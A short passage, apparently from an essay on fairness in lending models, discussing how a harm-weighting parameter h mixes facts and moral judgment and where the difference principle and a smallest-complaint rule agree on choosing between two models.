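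Other disagreements would remain even if everyone knew all of this. A director who thinks people who would repay must have equal chances, however much this harms other borrowers, will still think so whatever the value of h. Facts also cannot determine whether someone who would default has any claim to be considered, or whether a bank owes its applicants what a society owes its citizens.

The value of h depends partly on facts and partly on moral judgment. A study could show how often people who default lose their homes, but not how bad that is compared with the benefit of a loan that someone else repays. Directors who disagree about h should therefore first ask whether they disagree about what happens to borrowers or about how much it matters.

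Evidence can also make a moral disagreement less important. The difference principle and the smallest-complaint rule both select Model 2 if h is between 0.56 and 1.6, and both select Model 1 if it is above 2. They conflict if h is between 1.6 and 2, or between about 0.18 and 0.56. If the bank found that h was close to 1, a director who accepted the principle and one who accepted the rule could both support Model 2 without settling who was right.
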